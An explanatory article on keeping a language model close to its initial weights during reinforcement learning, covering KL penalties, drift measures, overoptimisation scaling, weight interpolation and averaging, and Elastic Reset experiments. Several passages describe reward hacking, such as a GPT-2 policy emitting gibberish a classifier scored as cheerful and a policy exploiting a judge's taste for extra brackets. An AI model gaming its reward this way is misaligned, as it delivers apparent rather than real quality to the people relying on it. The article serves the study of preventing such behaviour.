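# Anchoring a language model to its initial weights during reinforcement learning: resets, averaging and interpolation

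## What is drift, and how does the KL penalty limit it?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers usually finish its training with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system grades them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores never capture everything people want from an answer. If this training runs long enough, the model tends to lose some of its earlier skills, and in bad cases it stops producing recognisable language. Engineers therefore anchor the model to the version that existed before reinforcement learning. Most penalise the model when its probabilities for text move away from the original's. In a smaller body of work, researchers change the weights directly by resetting them, averaging them or moving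 them part of the way back.

### From pre-training to reinforcement learning

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the training recipe for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Most later pipelines follow the same order. In pre-training, the network first learns to predict the next token across a very large body of internet text. This gives it grammar, facts and a wide range of skills, but no settled habit of doing what a user asks. In supervised fine-tuning, human contractors write good answers to sample prompts (about 13,000 for InstructGPT), and the network learns to imitate them.

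The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. It is trained so that the difference between two answers' scores approximates the log odds that a person would prefer the first to the second. The reward model is used in place of human graders because paying people to grade every answer in a long training run would be too expensive.

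The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, here proximal policy optimisation (PPO), updates the policy's weights. The policy starts as a copy of the supervised model. That copy is the initial model, with weights θ0, and πθ(y|x) is the probability that a policy with weights θ gives answer y to prompt x. In some newer pipelines, a program that checks the final answer or a second language model acting as judge replaces the reward model.

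### What drift looks like

Drift is the policy's departure from the initial model. Reinforcement learning is meant to change the model, so drift is not necessarily harmful. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert uses "over-optimization" only for harmful drift, where a model learns so much from one reward that its performance elsewhere drops.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had GPT-2 continue excerpts from novels and rewarded it for cheerful text, as judged by a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. With nothing keeping it close to the initial model, the policy continued quite different excerpts with the same string: "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier rated this output 99.97% positive. Adding a bonus for varied output changed the gibberish but did not remove it.

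Part of this is reward hacking, in which the policy gained reward by exploiting the classifier's errors on text unlike any review. A better classifier would not have fixed everything, though. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that maximising average reward alone has a degenerate solution, which is to put all the probability on the single highest-scoring answer. This holds even if the reward matches human preferences perfectly and the training explores perfectly. They concede that a single best output might be acceptable in translation or summarisation, though the model would then no longer represent how uncertain it is.

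### KL divergence and the penalised reward

The standard remedy needs a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual one:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

Suppose that, for some prompt, the initial model gives a plain answer with probability 0.9 and a gushing one with probability 0.1. After some training, the policy gives each half the time. The KL divergence of the policy from the initial model is 0.5·ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.1), which is −0.29 + 0.80, or about 0.51 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. The order of the two models matters, because swapping them in the formula gives 0.37.

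Ziegler and colleagues subtracted this quantity from the reward, one answer at a time:

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log( πθ(y|x) / πθ0(y|x) )

Here r is the reward model's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, the policy loses 1.61β whenever it gushes, because it now gushes five times as often as the initial model, and gains 0.59β whenever it answers plainly. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the net loss equals β times the KL divergence. This average can be estimated from the samples that training already produces, without enumerating every possible answer.

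The penalised objective has an exact optimum:

π\*(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

where π0 is the initial model and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof takes one substitution. Rearranging the formula gives r = β log(π\*·Z/π0), and putting this into the average of R yields β log Z − β KL(πθ‖π\*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is largest, at zero, when the policy equals π\*. Korbak and colleagues read the result as Bayesian updating, with the initial model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. On this reading the penalty turns a search for the best answer into an approximation of a whole distribution, which is why it preserves fluency and variety.

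The optimal policy depends heavily on β. If the gushing answer earns a reward of 1 and the plain one 0, the optimal policy gushes 23% of the time at β = 1, 45% at β = 0.5, and more than 99.9% at β = 0.1. The penalty sets how much reward is needed to offset each unit of divergence, but it doesn't cap drift, so a large enough error in the reward will still outweigh it.

In practice β needs tuning. Ouyang and colleagues got their best human ratings with values around 0.01 to 0.02, and poor ratings at both 0 and 2. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different divergences, so in some experiments they set a target divergence (10 nats for the cheerful-text task judged by people) and used a controller to adjust β to reach it.

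### Three ways to measure drift, and why they disagree

The KL divergence in the penalty is one measure of drift. It measures how much less likely the policy's own text is, on average, under the initial model than under the policy.

Perplexity on human text depends on the KL divergence in the other direction, from the human distribution to the policy. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability, per token, that the policy gives to text people have written, and lower is better. Its logarithm equals the entropy of the human text, which doesn't depend on the model, plus this divergence, so a rise in perplexity on a fixed set of documents means the divergence has risen. In *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, using PPO with a KL penalty. Perplexity on real reviews rose from 32.45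 to 33.45, which means the divergence rose by about 0.03 nats per token, or 3 nats over a review of a hundred tokens.

Perplexity can detect a collapse onto a few good answers that KL divergence barely registers, but it can miss rare gibberish that KL detects. In the two-answer example, a policy that always gives the plain answer has a KL divergence from the initial model of ln(1/0.9), about 0.1 nats, which looks like very little drift. But if people gush one time in ten, the policy gives a tenth of human text zero probability, so its perplexity is infinite. (Real models never quite reach zero, so in practice the perplexity is large but finite.) Now suppose a policy behaves exactly like the initial model except that one answer in a hundred is a string to which the initial model gives probability e^−200. Its KL divergence is about 1.9 nats, but every human document loses only 1% of its probability,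 so perplexity hardly changes.

Benchmark scores instead measure whether the model keeps particular skills. Ouyang and colleagues call the losses they found here an "alignment tax". With a few worked examples in the prompt, their 175-billion-parameter supervised model scored 65.9 on the reading test SQuAD, 35.9 on DROP (reading with arithmetic) and 35.1 on French-to-English translation. After PPO with the KL penalty on throughout, the scores fell to 52.0, 27.8 and 26.6.

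They then tried a stronger penalty on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising β to 100 times its default with the pre-trained model as the reference, but the losses on SQuAD and DROP remained. Mixing ordinary pre-training updates into the reinforcement learning did help, bringing the large model back to 69.9, 33.3 and 36.8. The penalty probably failed because it acts only on answers to the training prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers and seldom included reading-comprehension tests.

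Perplexity can also fail to reflect such losses. When Noukhovitch and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with PPO to answer technical questions, its perplexity on the question-and-answer data rose only slightly, from 4.43 to 4.62, but the share of HumanEval programming problems it solved on the first try fell from 11.0% to 7.8%. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so this is a drop of about five problems, which is weak evidence on its own, but it is in the same direction as the InstructGPT results.

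### The reward–drift frontier

A policy can gain more reward by drifting further, so a single final score is weak evidence of which method is better. It is more useful to compare methods by their reward–drift frontiers, the curves showing the best reward each method reaches at each level of drift. Researchers trace a frontier by repeating training with different values of β, or by plotting successive checkpoints of one run. One method is better outright if its curve shows more reward at every level of drift.

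Ziegler and colleagues made an early plot of reward against KL that included the theoretical optimum. They estimated this optimum by sampling many continuations from the initial model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After two million training samples, the number used in their main experiments, the policies were still well short of the optimum, but longer training closed most of the gap.

A frontier depends on whose reward goes on the axis. This is where the best-known complaint about the KL penalty comes from. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted to see what happens to true quality as a policy climbs a learned reward. Human grading at that scale was too expensive, so they let a 6-billion-parameter reward model play the human. This "gold" model labelled the comparisons from which smaller proxy reward models learned, and the policy trained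 only against a proxy. The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose, peaked and fell, following the curve

R(d) = d(a − b ln d), where d = √KL(πθ‖π0)

with constants a and b that depend on the proxy. It peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the same curve to methods that learn straight from preference pairs without a separate reward model, so the decline is not peculiar to PPO.

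Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty and found that the gold score, their measure of true quality, depended only on how far the policy had moved. A penalised run followed the same gold curve as an unpenalised one but stopped sooner, so stopping the unpenalised run early had the same effect. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, but that only widened the gap between apparent and true quality. They turned the penalty off for the rest of their experiments.

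They also warned that the result might be sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO on its own discourages large changes between one update and the next. The finding covers one setup with one family of models.

They also doubted that KL was a good measure. Best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, has a divergence of ln n − (n−1)/n, so even n = 1,000 gives only about 6 nats. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL for the same improvement. Some changes to a policy raise the divergence without affecting the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot. KL is a sound measure within one method but a doubtful one for comparing methods, which matters for any claim that a weight-based method performs better at equal KL.

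### Other complaints, and what later work found

The penalty also slows learning. In the film-review task, Noukhovitch and colleagues found that a larger β gave a better frontier but made the reward rise more slowly. The better frontier doesn't necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues' results, because it used the same reward model that the policy was optimising, and Gao and colleagues had also seen the penalty improve the proxy's curve. The penalty also takes extra memory and compute, since calculating the log ratio requires keeping the initial model in memory and running it on every sample. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) argues that where a program can check the answer, the penalty may bring no benefit and may even hold the policy back.

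Since 2022, the evidence on whether the penalty helps has differed by the kind of reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen 2.5 models, tuning the penalty strength in the instruction-following runs. The first three rows show the percentage of answers that a GPT-4.1 Nano judge preferred to a reference answer, and the other rows show accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

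| Source of reward | Policy size | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 |
| Learned reward model | 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 |
| Learned reward model | 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 |
| Rule that checks the answer | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 |
| Rule that checks the answer | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 |
| Language model as judge | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 |
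| Language model as judge | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 |

With a learned reward, the penalty helped at every size, even though the unpenalised runs used early stopping. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that early stopping does the same job. The paper promotes a rival to the KL penalty, so bias in the penalty's favour seems unlikely. The most striking result is in the last row, where the larger policy ended far below where it started when trained without the penalty. In the smaller policy's unpenalised run, the judge wrongly rewarded excess brackets and invented formatting tags. When the reward came from a rule that checks the answer, the penalty made no real difference to the larger model and lowered the smaller one's score by eight points.

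Other results on checkable tasks are less consistent. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) reports almost the same average accuracy over five benchmarks with the penalty (53.4%) as without it (54.0%). *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that training easily collapsed without the penalty and that a β of only 0.0001 prevented this. In *APO* (2025), a study of models that handle images as well as text, the unpenalised model learned its reasoning tasks faster but did worse on general benchmarks. Ackermann and colleagues note that the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams dropped the penalty for rule-based rewards in 2025, while the Kimi team kept it for stability.

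So the complaint that the penalty does not improve true quality has not held up in general, at least where the policy can exploit flaws in the reward. The complaints about speed and compute still hold.

### Acting on the weights

The KL penalty works in output space, comparing models by the probabilities they give to text, while the alternatives work in weight space, on the parameters themselves. A reset, the core of Elastic Reset, overwrites the policy's weights partway through training with an earlier or averaged copy. Averaging takes the mean of several sets of weights, from successive checkpoints of one run or the end points of separate runs. Interpolation picks a point (1−α)θ0 + αθ on the straight line between the initial weights θ0 and the trained weights θ, so α = 0 gives the initial model and α = 1 the trained one. *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) combines averaging with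 interpolation and keeps a KL penalty, measured against a reference model that changes during training.

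## How much does a change in the weights change a model's outputs?

Resets, averaging and interpolation all act on the update vector δ = θ − θ0, which lists how far training has moved each weight. Drift, however, is a change in the answers the policy gives, and whether a smaller δ means less drift depends on how the network turns weights into probabilities. A simple formula describes this for small updates, but it can fail for large ones, which a long reinforcement learning run may well produce.

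### The local rule

Fix a prompt, and let p_θ(y) be the probability that a model with weights θ gives answer y. The KL divergence between the initial model and a slightly altered one is

KL(p_θ0 ‖ p_θ0+δ) = E[ log p_θ0(y) − log p_θ0+δ(y) ]

where E averages over answers drawn from the initial model. Now expand the second logarithm in powers of δ. Its constant term cancels the first logarithm. The next term, linear in δ, contains the average gradient of log p, where the gradient is the vector of slopes with respect to each weight. This average is zero. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so averaging it just adds up the gradients of all the probabilities, and the probabilities always sum to one. The first term to survive is quadratic:

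KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, where F = E[ ∇log p(y) ∇log p(y)ᵀ ]

*Natural Gradient Methods* (2023) and *Second-Order Multi-Level Variance Correction for Modality Competition in Multimodal Models* (2026) cover these steps in more detail. Swapping the two models in the KL changes only the smaller, third-order terms, so the rule also applies to the KL direction used in the penalty.

F is the Fisher information matrix, which has a row and a column for every weight. Each diagonal entry is the average squared response of the model's log probabilities to a small change in one weight. Each off-diagonal entry shows whether small changes to two different weights tend to shift the log probabilities of the same answers in the same direction, so that their effects add, or in opposite directions. The matrix determines how much any small update changes the model's outputs, but for a model with 7 billion weights it would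 have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to write out.

In a model with only two weights and F = diag(100, 0.01), shifting the first weight by 0.1 gives ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 nats of KL. The same shift in the second weight gives 0.00005 nats, ten thousand times less. The second weight alone would have to move by 10 to produce 0.5 nats. Two policies can therefore be the same distance from the initial weights even though one gives visibly different answers from the initial model and the other gives practically the same ones.

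Real networks are at least this lopsided. Directions in which a small change alters the predictions a lot are called "stiff", and those in which it hardly matters are called "sloppy" (*From Overparameterised Expressions to Parsimonious Models*, 2026). According to *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025), the overwhelming majority of directions in typical deep networks are sloppy, and many have no effect at all because of symmetries in the architecture. A ReLU unit, for instance, passes on positive inputs and outputs zero for the rest, so multiplying its incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

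Under the local rule, a KL penalty therefore pulls back on δ with a force proportional to Fδ. If both weights in the example have moved by 0.1, the pull on the first is ten thousand times stronger than the pull on the second. Interpolation instead multiplies both movements by the same α, regardless of how much each affects the output.

Scaling every direction equally has one advantage. F depends on the prompts as well as the model, so a direction that is sloppy for customer requests could be stiff for reading-comprehension questions. The penalty misses drift that appears only on kinds of prompts not used in training, as probably happened with InstructGPT's reading scores. Replacing δ by αδ multiplies ½ δᵀFδ by α² whatever F is, so to this order of approximation it reduces drift on every kind of prompt, including those. But it also shrinks useful changes that caused no drift.

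### KL and reward along a fixed line

If δ is small enough for the local rule, the KL of the policy at θ0 + αδ grows as α² for α between 0 and 1. Reward grows roughly in proportion to α, because the initial model was not trained on this reward and there is no reason to expect it to be at a maximum, where the slope would be zero. Moving halfway back to the initial weights should therefore keep half the reward gain and a quarter of the KL.

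Together the two rules imply that reward is proportional to √KL. Anthropic researchers saw roughly this relation while training assistants of up to 52 billion parameters. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explains it by the same expansion and concludes that most of the training stayed in the region where small-change approximations hold. It also conjectures that this region might separate training that concentrates a model on behaviours it already has from training that teaches it something new. Gao and colleagues use √KL as the variable in their fitted overoptimisation curves because of this relation.

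The square-root relation between reward and KL is weaker evidence for small changes than it seems. Suppose the reward model's scores for the initial model's answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The optimum of the penalised objective reweights the answers by exp(r/β). This raises the average score by σ²/β and gives a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²) nats from the initial model, so the gain is exactly σ√(2KL), however large the KL. A plot of reward against √KL can therefore be a straight line even when the changes are large, provided there are better answers left to find.

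Reward falling more slowly than KL also does not show that interpolation beats stopping the run earlier. If training moved the weights in a straight line, the points θ0 + αδ would be the run's own earlier checkpoints, so interpolation can do better than early stopping only if the path is not straight.

Interpolating back toward the initial weights could work better than stopping early if δ has two parts, a steady movement that raises reward and a random walk that raises KL without raising reward. After half the steps, a random walk's expected squared distance is half its final value, so stopping halfway keeps half the reward gain and half of the random walk's KL. Interpolating halfway back from the final weights also keeps half the reward gain, but it halves the random walk's distance and so keeps only a quarter of its KL. The size of this advantage depends on the size of the random part.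 Gao and colleagues found that KL grew about quadratically with the number of steps without a KL penalty, as one would expect if steady movement dominated. That leaves less room for a gain from interpolation, at least in their runs.

### When the update is large

A language model computes a score for each possible next token, then converts the scores into probabilities. A toy model with only two answers, A and B, shows how this affects interpolation. Its log-odds is the logarithm of P(A)/P(B). The model starts at even odds, a log-odds of 0, and training moves it toward A, the answer that earns reward. If the scores change linearly with the weights, the model halfway between the initial and trained weights has half the trained model's log-odds. The numbers in the table are calculated for this toy model, not measured on a real one. For comparison, the table includes a mixture that uses the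 initial model half the time and the trained model half the time.

| Log-odds after training | P(A) after training | Halfway in log-odds: gain in P(A) kept | Halfway in log-odds: KL kept | Half-and-half mixture: gain in P(A) kept | Half-and-half mixture: KL kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 53% | 27% | 50% | 24% |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 54% | 50% | 20% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99% | 94% | 50% | 19% |

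The first row is close to the local rule. In the last row, interpolating halfway hardly changes the model's outputs. At a log-odds of 5 the model already gives A more than 99% of the time, so the second half of the update mostly made a near-certain answer more certain. Halving the KL requires α ≈ 0.21, which still keeps 78% of the gain.

The KL of a full answer is the sum of the KL at each token, averaged over text sampled from the policy. A total of 50 nats could come from 450 tokens at which the log-odds moved by 1, or from 72 tokens at which they moved by 10. Interpolating halfway would leave about 14 nats in the first case and 47 in the second. So a trained policy's total KL is a poor guide to how much drift a given α will remove. The second case is plausible, because the Anthropic researchers note that reinforcement learning typically leaves models with much narrower output distributions.

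If training reached the exact optimum of the penalised objective, π0·exp(r/β)/Z, interpolating log probabilities would give the optimum for a stronger penalty. Taking a share α of the change in log probability gives π0·exp(αr/β)/Z, which is the optimum for a penalty of β/α. For instance, going halfway back from a policy trained with β = 0.5 gives the policy that β = 1 would have produced. In the example of the gushing and the plain answer, this reduces gushing from 45% to 23%. In this ideal case, every interpolated policy earns the most reward possible at its level of KL. Someone could then train one policy with a weak penalty and choose the effective strength afterwards.

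The ideal case requires an exact optimum and log probabilities that change linearly with the weights, apart from the normalising constant, and real training guarantees neither. Even in the ideal case, the reward can be wrong. If the optimum at β = 0.5 exploits a flaw in the reward model, the policy at β = 1 still exploits it, though less.

### The WARP bounds on KL

Ramé and colleagues give a more formal account in an appendix to the WARP paper. Their lemma for interpolation toward the initial model is

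KL(π_α ‖ π0) ≤ α · KL(π_1 ‖ π0)

where π_α is the policy at position α and π_1 the fully trained one. Halfway back, the policy should have at most half the drift.

The proof assumes that the model's predictions change linearly with the weights between θ0 and θ. From this the paper concludes that the interpolated policy gives each answer a probability of roughly (1−α)π0 + απ1, a mixture of the two models' probabilities. KL divergence is convex, so the KL of a mixture is at most the weighted average of the KLs of its parts. The bound follows because the initial model has zero KL from itself.

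A companion lemma shows that when two policies start from the same initial model, the KL of their average is at most the average of their KLs. The local rule gives the same result in more detail. If each policy has KL equal to K, their average has KL of ½K + ¼ δ₁ᵀFδ₂, where δ₁ and δ₂ are the two update vectors. The last term is zero if the updates have unrelated effects on the output, so averaging halves the KL. If the two runs learned exactly the same thing, the term equals ½K and averaging does not reduce the KL. The term can be nonzero even when δ₁ and δ₂ are at right angles, because F can stretch directions unequally.

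The weak step in the proof goes from linear predictions to a mixture of probabilities. If the scores change linearly instead, the interpolated policy follows the log-odds columns of the table, not the mixture columns. For small updates the difference is negligible (log-odds interpolation keeps 27% of the KL and a mixture keeps 24%). When the log-odds have moved by 10, a mixture keeps 19% of the KL, well inside the bound of 50%, while log-odds interpolation keeps 94%. In the two-answer model, the halfway bound fails once the trained log-odds pass about 3.6, when the policy picks A about 97% of the time. The lemma therefore holds for small updates but can fail for nearly deterministic policies. Ramé and colleagues point to other work on the limits of the linear assumption.

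The lemma is part of an argument that interpolation gives a good reward–drift frontier. The argument also assumes that the interpolated policy earns at least the weighted average of the two end points' rewards. On a plot of reward against KL, every interpolated policy then lies above the straight line from the initial model to the trained one. This conclusion can hold even where the lemma fails. In the last row of the table, the halfway policy breaks the KL bound, but it keeps 99% of the gain at 94% of the KL, so it is still above the line. This is a weak test, though, because choosing randomly between the two models for each answer also passes it, and an ordinary training run usually does better. It is more useful to compare interpolated policies with the run's own checkpoints, as WARP's experiments do. The lemmas do not address that comparison.

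Their measurements on a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model suggest that real policies fall between the two extremes in the table. The KL curve was "convex (and almost linear)" in α, so the bound held, but KL shrank much more slowly than α² as α decreased. The reward curve was concave, with most of the gain coming from the first part of the update, so stepping back helped here mainly because it gave up little reward. Either a mix of mild and near-certain tokens or a network whose scores change nonlinearly with its weights would produce a KL curve like this.

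### Linear mode connectivity

All of this assumes that the models between the two end points work, which the design of a neural network does not guarantee. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) points out that some changes to the weights, such as reordering the neurons in a layer, don't change the network's outputs. Suppose one network has a neuron that detects praise and another that detects insults, and a second network is identical except that these two neurons have swapped places. The two networks give the same output for every input. But the model midway between them has two copies of a neuron that responds partly to praise and partly to insults, so it can't tell them apart.

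Two networks are linearly mode connected when performance holds up all along the straight line between their weights. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, 2019) measured this by the error barrier, which is the highest error anywhere on the line minus the average error of the two ends. They trained an image classifier for some number of steps, made two copies, finished training each copy on the data in a different random order, and then tested 30 points on the line between them. They counted a barrier below two percentage points as no barrier.

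When they made the copies at the very start, from random weights, the error on the line rose to the level of random guessing for every network but the smallest. The barrier disappeared if the copies shared an early phase of training, which was 3% of training for one small network (ResNet-20) and 20% for a larger one (ResNet-50). The barriers were indistinguishable from before when they gave the copies in two of the small networks a full-length run after the split, so in those networks late copies don't stay connected only because they have less time to move apart.

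Fine-tuned models share more than an early phase of training, since they start from the same fully trained network. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) took a network pre-trained on ordinary photographs and fine-tuned separate copies on clip art, sketches or chest X-rays. They found no barrier between copies tuned on the same task. Networks trained from scratch did have barriers between them, even when both began from the same random weights. The fine-tuned copies were also closer together. On clip art they were 178 units apart, compared with 822 for the networks trained from scratch. On chest X-rays the distances were 200 and 255, so distance alone is unlikely to explain the barriers.

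More recent work on language models gives similar reasons to expect connection after fine-tuning. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) argues that fine-tuned checkpoints share a long training history and that large networks have more room for low-error lines, but adds that neither fact makes an arbitrary merge safe. The connection fails without the shared history. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) re-initialised and retrained entire transformers (the type of network behind current language models) and found no connecting line on large text collections such as One Billion Word, even after searching over ways to match up the models' attention heads.

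The most serious counterexample comes from text classifiers. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT, an earlier language model, many times on each of three tasks, changing only the random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting weights of a small added output layer. Some pairs of models trained on the same task had large barriers between them. The models fell into clusters, with connections between models in the same cluster but not between clusters. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, models in one cluster relied mainly on shared words, so they tended to accept that "The dog was scared by the cat" follows from "The dog scared the cat." Models in the other cluster used syntax. With more training, models well inside a cluster became more firmly part of it, and the clusters did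 not come together.

This result matters most for averaging separate runs, because two policies could learn different strategies from the same reward and their average could perform poorly. Policies trained by reinforcement learning may be somewhat safer to average than Juneja and colleagues' classifiers, since they need no new output layer and can start from exactly the same weights. They could still diverge because the order of prompts and the sampled answers vary randomly between runs.

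Connectivity studies usually compare two models trained to do the same task about equally well. Interpolating back to the initial model is different because the trained policy is meant to earn a higher reward, so the reward should ideally rise steadily from the initial model to the trained policy. The reward assumption in the WARP paper is a version of this condition, and it held on the Gemma policies. Even when the reward rises smoothly, the policy can have moved a long way from the initial model on other text. Checking takes fairly little compute, because measuring reward, KL and a few skill benchmarks at each value of α requires no further training. Ramé and colleagues evaluated six values between 0 and 1.

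## How does Elastic Reset work, and how well does it do?

Interpolation moves a policy back toward its initial weights once, after training. Elastic Reset, which Noukhovitch and colleagues proposed in 2023, does this several times during training, and the policy continues learning from each new position. This helps only if the policy relearns how to earn reward faster than it drifts again.

### Two earlier kinds of reset

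One precedent for Elastic Reset comes from agents that play Atari games or control simulated robots. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues argued that such agents fit their earliest experiences too closely and then learn poorly from later ones. In one demonstration, they updated an agent 100,000 times on the first 100 data points it collected, and it did not recover even after almost a million further steps of experience. In a related test, a new agent learned well from the experience a handicapped agent had collected, so the fault lay in the network and not the data. They proposed re-initialising some or all of the network's layers at intervals while keeping the replay buffer, the store of past experience on which the agent trains. Performance drops after each reset, and the agent then relearns from the buffer, often to a higher level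 than before.

This recipe would need changes to work for language models. Resetting to random weights would erase everything the model learned in pre-training, so the reset has to go to some other set of weights. PPO also keeps no replay buffer. It trains on answers the current policy has just written and then discards them, so a policy reset to its starting point would have no stored experience to help it catch up.

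The other precedent, *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), deals with language directly. It builds on iterated learning, a theory of how human languages evolve. In this theory, each generation learns from a limited sample of the previous generation's speech, and usages that are hard to learn tend to drop out. The training method starts with a pre-trained student model and copies it to make a teacher. The teacher trains on the task reward for a while, then writes a batch of sentences that the student learns to imitate. A copy of the improved student becomes the next teacher, and the cycle repeats. Because the student sees only a limited sample, it should learn much of the teacher's skill at the task but miss some of the odd language the teacher developed during training.

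Elastic Reset still returns repeatedly to an earlier model but drops the imitation phase, which requires a new data set and a period of supervised training in every cycle. Aaron Courville is a co-author of all three papers, which may be how the two ideas came to be combined.

### The procedure

The method keeps three sets of weights of the same size: the policy θ, the initial weights θ0, and an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy, written θ̄. All three are identical at the start. Training then repeats this loop:

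1. Update the policy with PPO or another reinforcement learning algorithm.
2. Move the average slightly toward the policy: θ̄ ← ρθ̄ + (1−ρ)θ.
3. Every n steps, copy the average into the policy (θ ← θ̄), then copy the initial weights into the average (θ̄ ← θ0).

The policy has to copy the average before the average goes back to θ0, or it would lose everything it had learned. Writing out the average after n updates shows where a reset lands:

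θ̄ = ρⁿθ0 + (1−ρ)(θₙ + ρθₙ₋₁ + ρ²θₙ₋₂ + … + ρⁿ⁻¹θ₁)

After n updates, the initial weights θ0 make up a share ρⁿ of the average, and the policy's checkpoints make up the rest, with recent ones weighted most. With ρ = 0.9 and ten updates, θ0's share is 35%. A reset therefore interpolates between θ0 and a weighted average of the run's checkpoints, with α = 1 − ρⁿ. How strongly it anchors the policy depends on both ρ and n.

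PPO trains a value function alongside the policy. This second network predicts, from a half-written answer, how much reward the finished answer will earn, and PPO reinforces choices that lead to more than the prediction. Noukhovitch and colleagues don't reset the value function when they reset the policy. It therefore preserves information about the reward from earlier training, which is roughly what the replay buffer did for Nikishin and colleagues. This probably has a drawback in the first updates after each reset. The value function was trained on answers from a policy that earned more reward, so for a while most answers fall short of its predictions. PPO then discourages much of what the policy writes, unless the implementation rescales the differences between actual and predicted reward, as many do.

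Elastic Reset stores two extra copies of the weights in memory but never has to run them, whereas a KL penalty requires running the initial model on every sample. Elastic Reset saves this computation only when it replaces the penalty, and two of its three experiments still used the penalty.

### Translation through a third language

The first experiment uses a translation game that Lu and colleagues had also used. One model translates French into English, and a second translates that English into German. The reward depends only on the German, so the models can turn English words into a private code instead of writing good English. Noukhovitch and colleagues scored both languages with BLEU, which grades a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human reference. They used German BLEU to measure performance on the task and English BLEU to measure drift.

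Elastic Reset scored 32.9 on German (the task) and 36.3 on English (fluency), while the KL penalty scored 33.2 and 30.8. The resets were 0.3 points worse on the task but 5.5 points better on fluency, the largest margin in the paper. This is also the only one of the three experiments that compared the resets with the penalty instead of combining the two.

Both scores use human references, so a policy cannot raise them by exploiting the errors of a learned reward model. This makes the experiment cleaner than the other two, but it is far from current practice because the models are small, the task is narrow, and the reward does not come from human preferences.

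### Film reviews with GPT-2

The second experiment is the film-review task, in which GPT-2 earns reward for positive text. The task and its settings come from *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing?* (Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2022). The policy reads up to 64 tokens of a real review and writes the next 48, and a sentiment classifier scores the result from 0 to 1.

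| Task | Measure | KL penalty | Elastic Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | German BLEU (higher is better) | 33.2 | 32.9 |
| Translation | English BLEU (higher is better) | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| Film reviews | Sentiment (higher is better) | 0.596 | 0.611 |
| Film reviews | Perplexity (lower is better) | 33.45 | 33.32 |
| Technical questions | Reward gain (higher is better) | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Technical questions | Perplexity (lower is better) | 4.62 | 4.57 |
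| Technical questions | HumanEval, solved on first try | 7.8% | 11.0% |

On film reviews, Elastic Reset did slightly better on both measures, by 0.015 in sentiment and 0.13 in perplexity. In the five-seed runs of Ramamurthy and colleagues, PPO under similar settings varied from seed to seed by 0.01 to 0.02 in sentiment and by 0.2 to 0.4 in perplexity. With five seeds per method and a spread of 0.02, the standard error of the difference in sentiment would be about 0.013. The sentiment gap is roughly one standard error, so it could easily be noise.

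Readers would also find the perplexity margin of 0.13 points hard to notice. Ramamurthy and colleagues asked people to rate the coherence of continuations from PPO with and without a KL limit. Removing the limit raised perplexity by about eight points, roughly sixty times that margin, and lowered the average coherence rating from 3.46 to 3.16, though the raters agreed poorly with one another.

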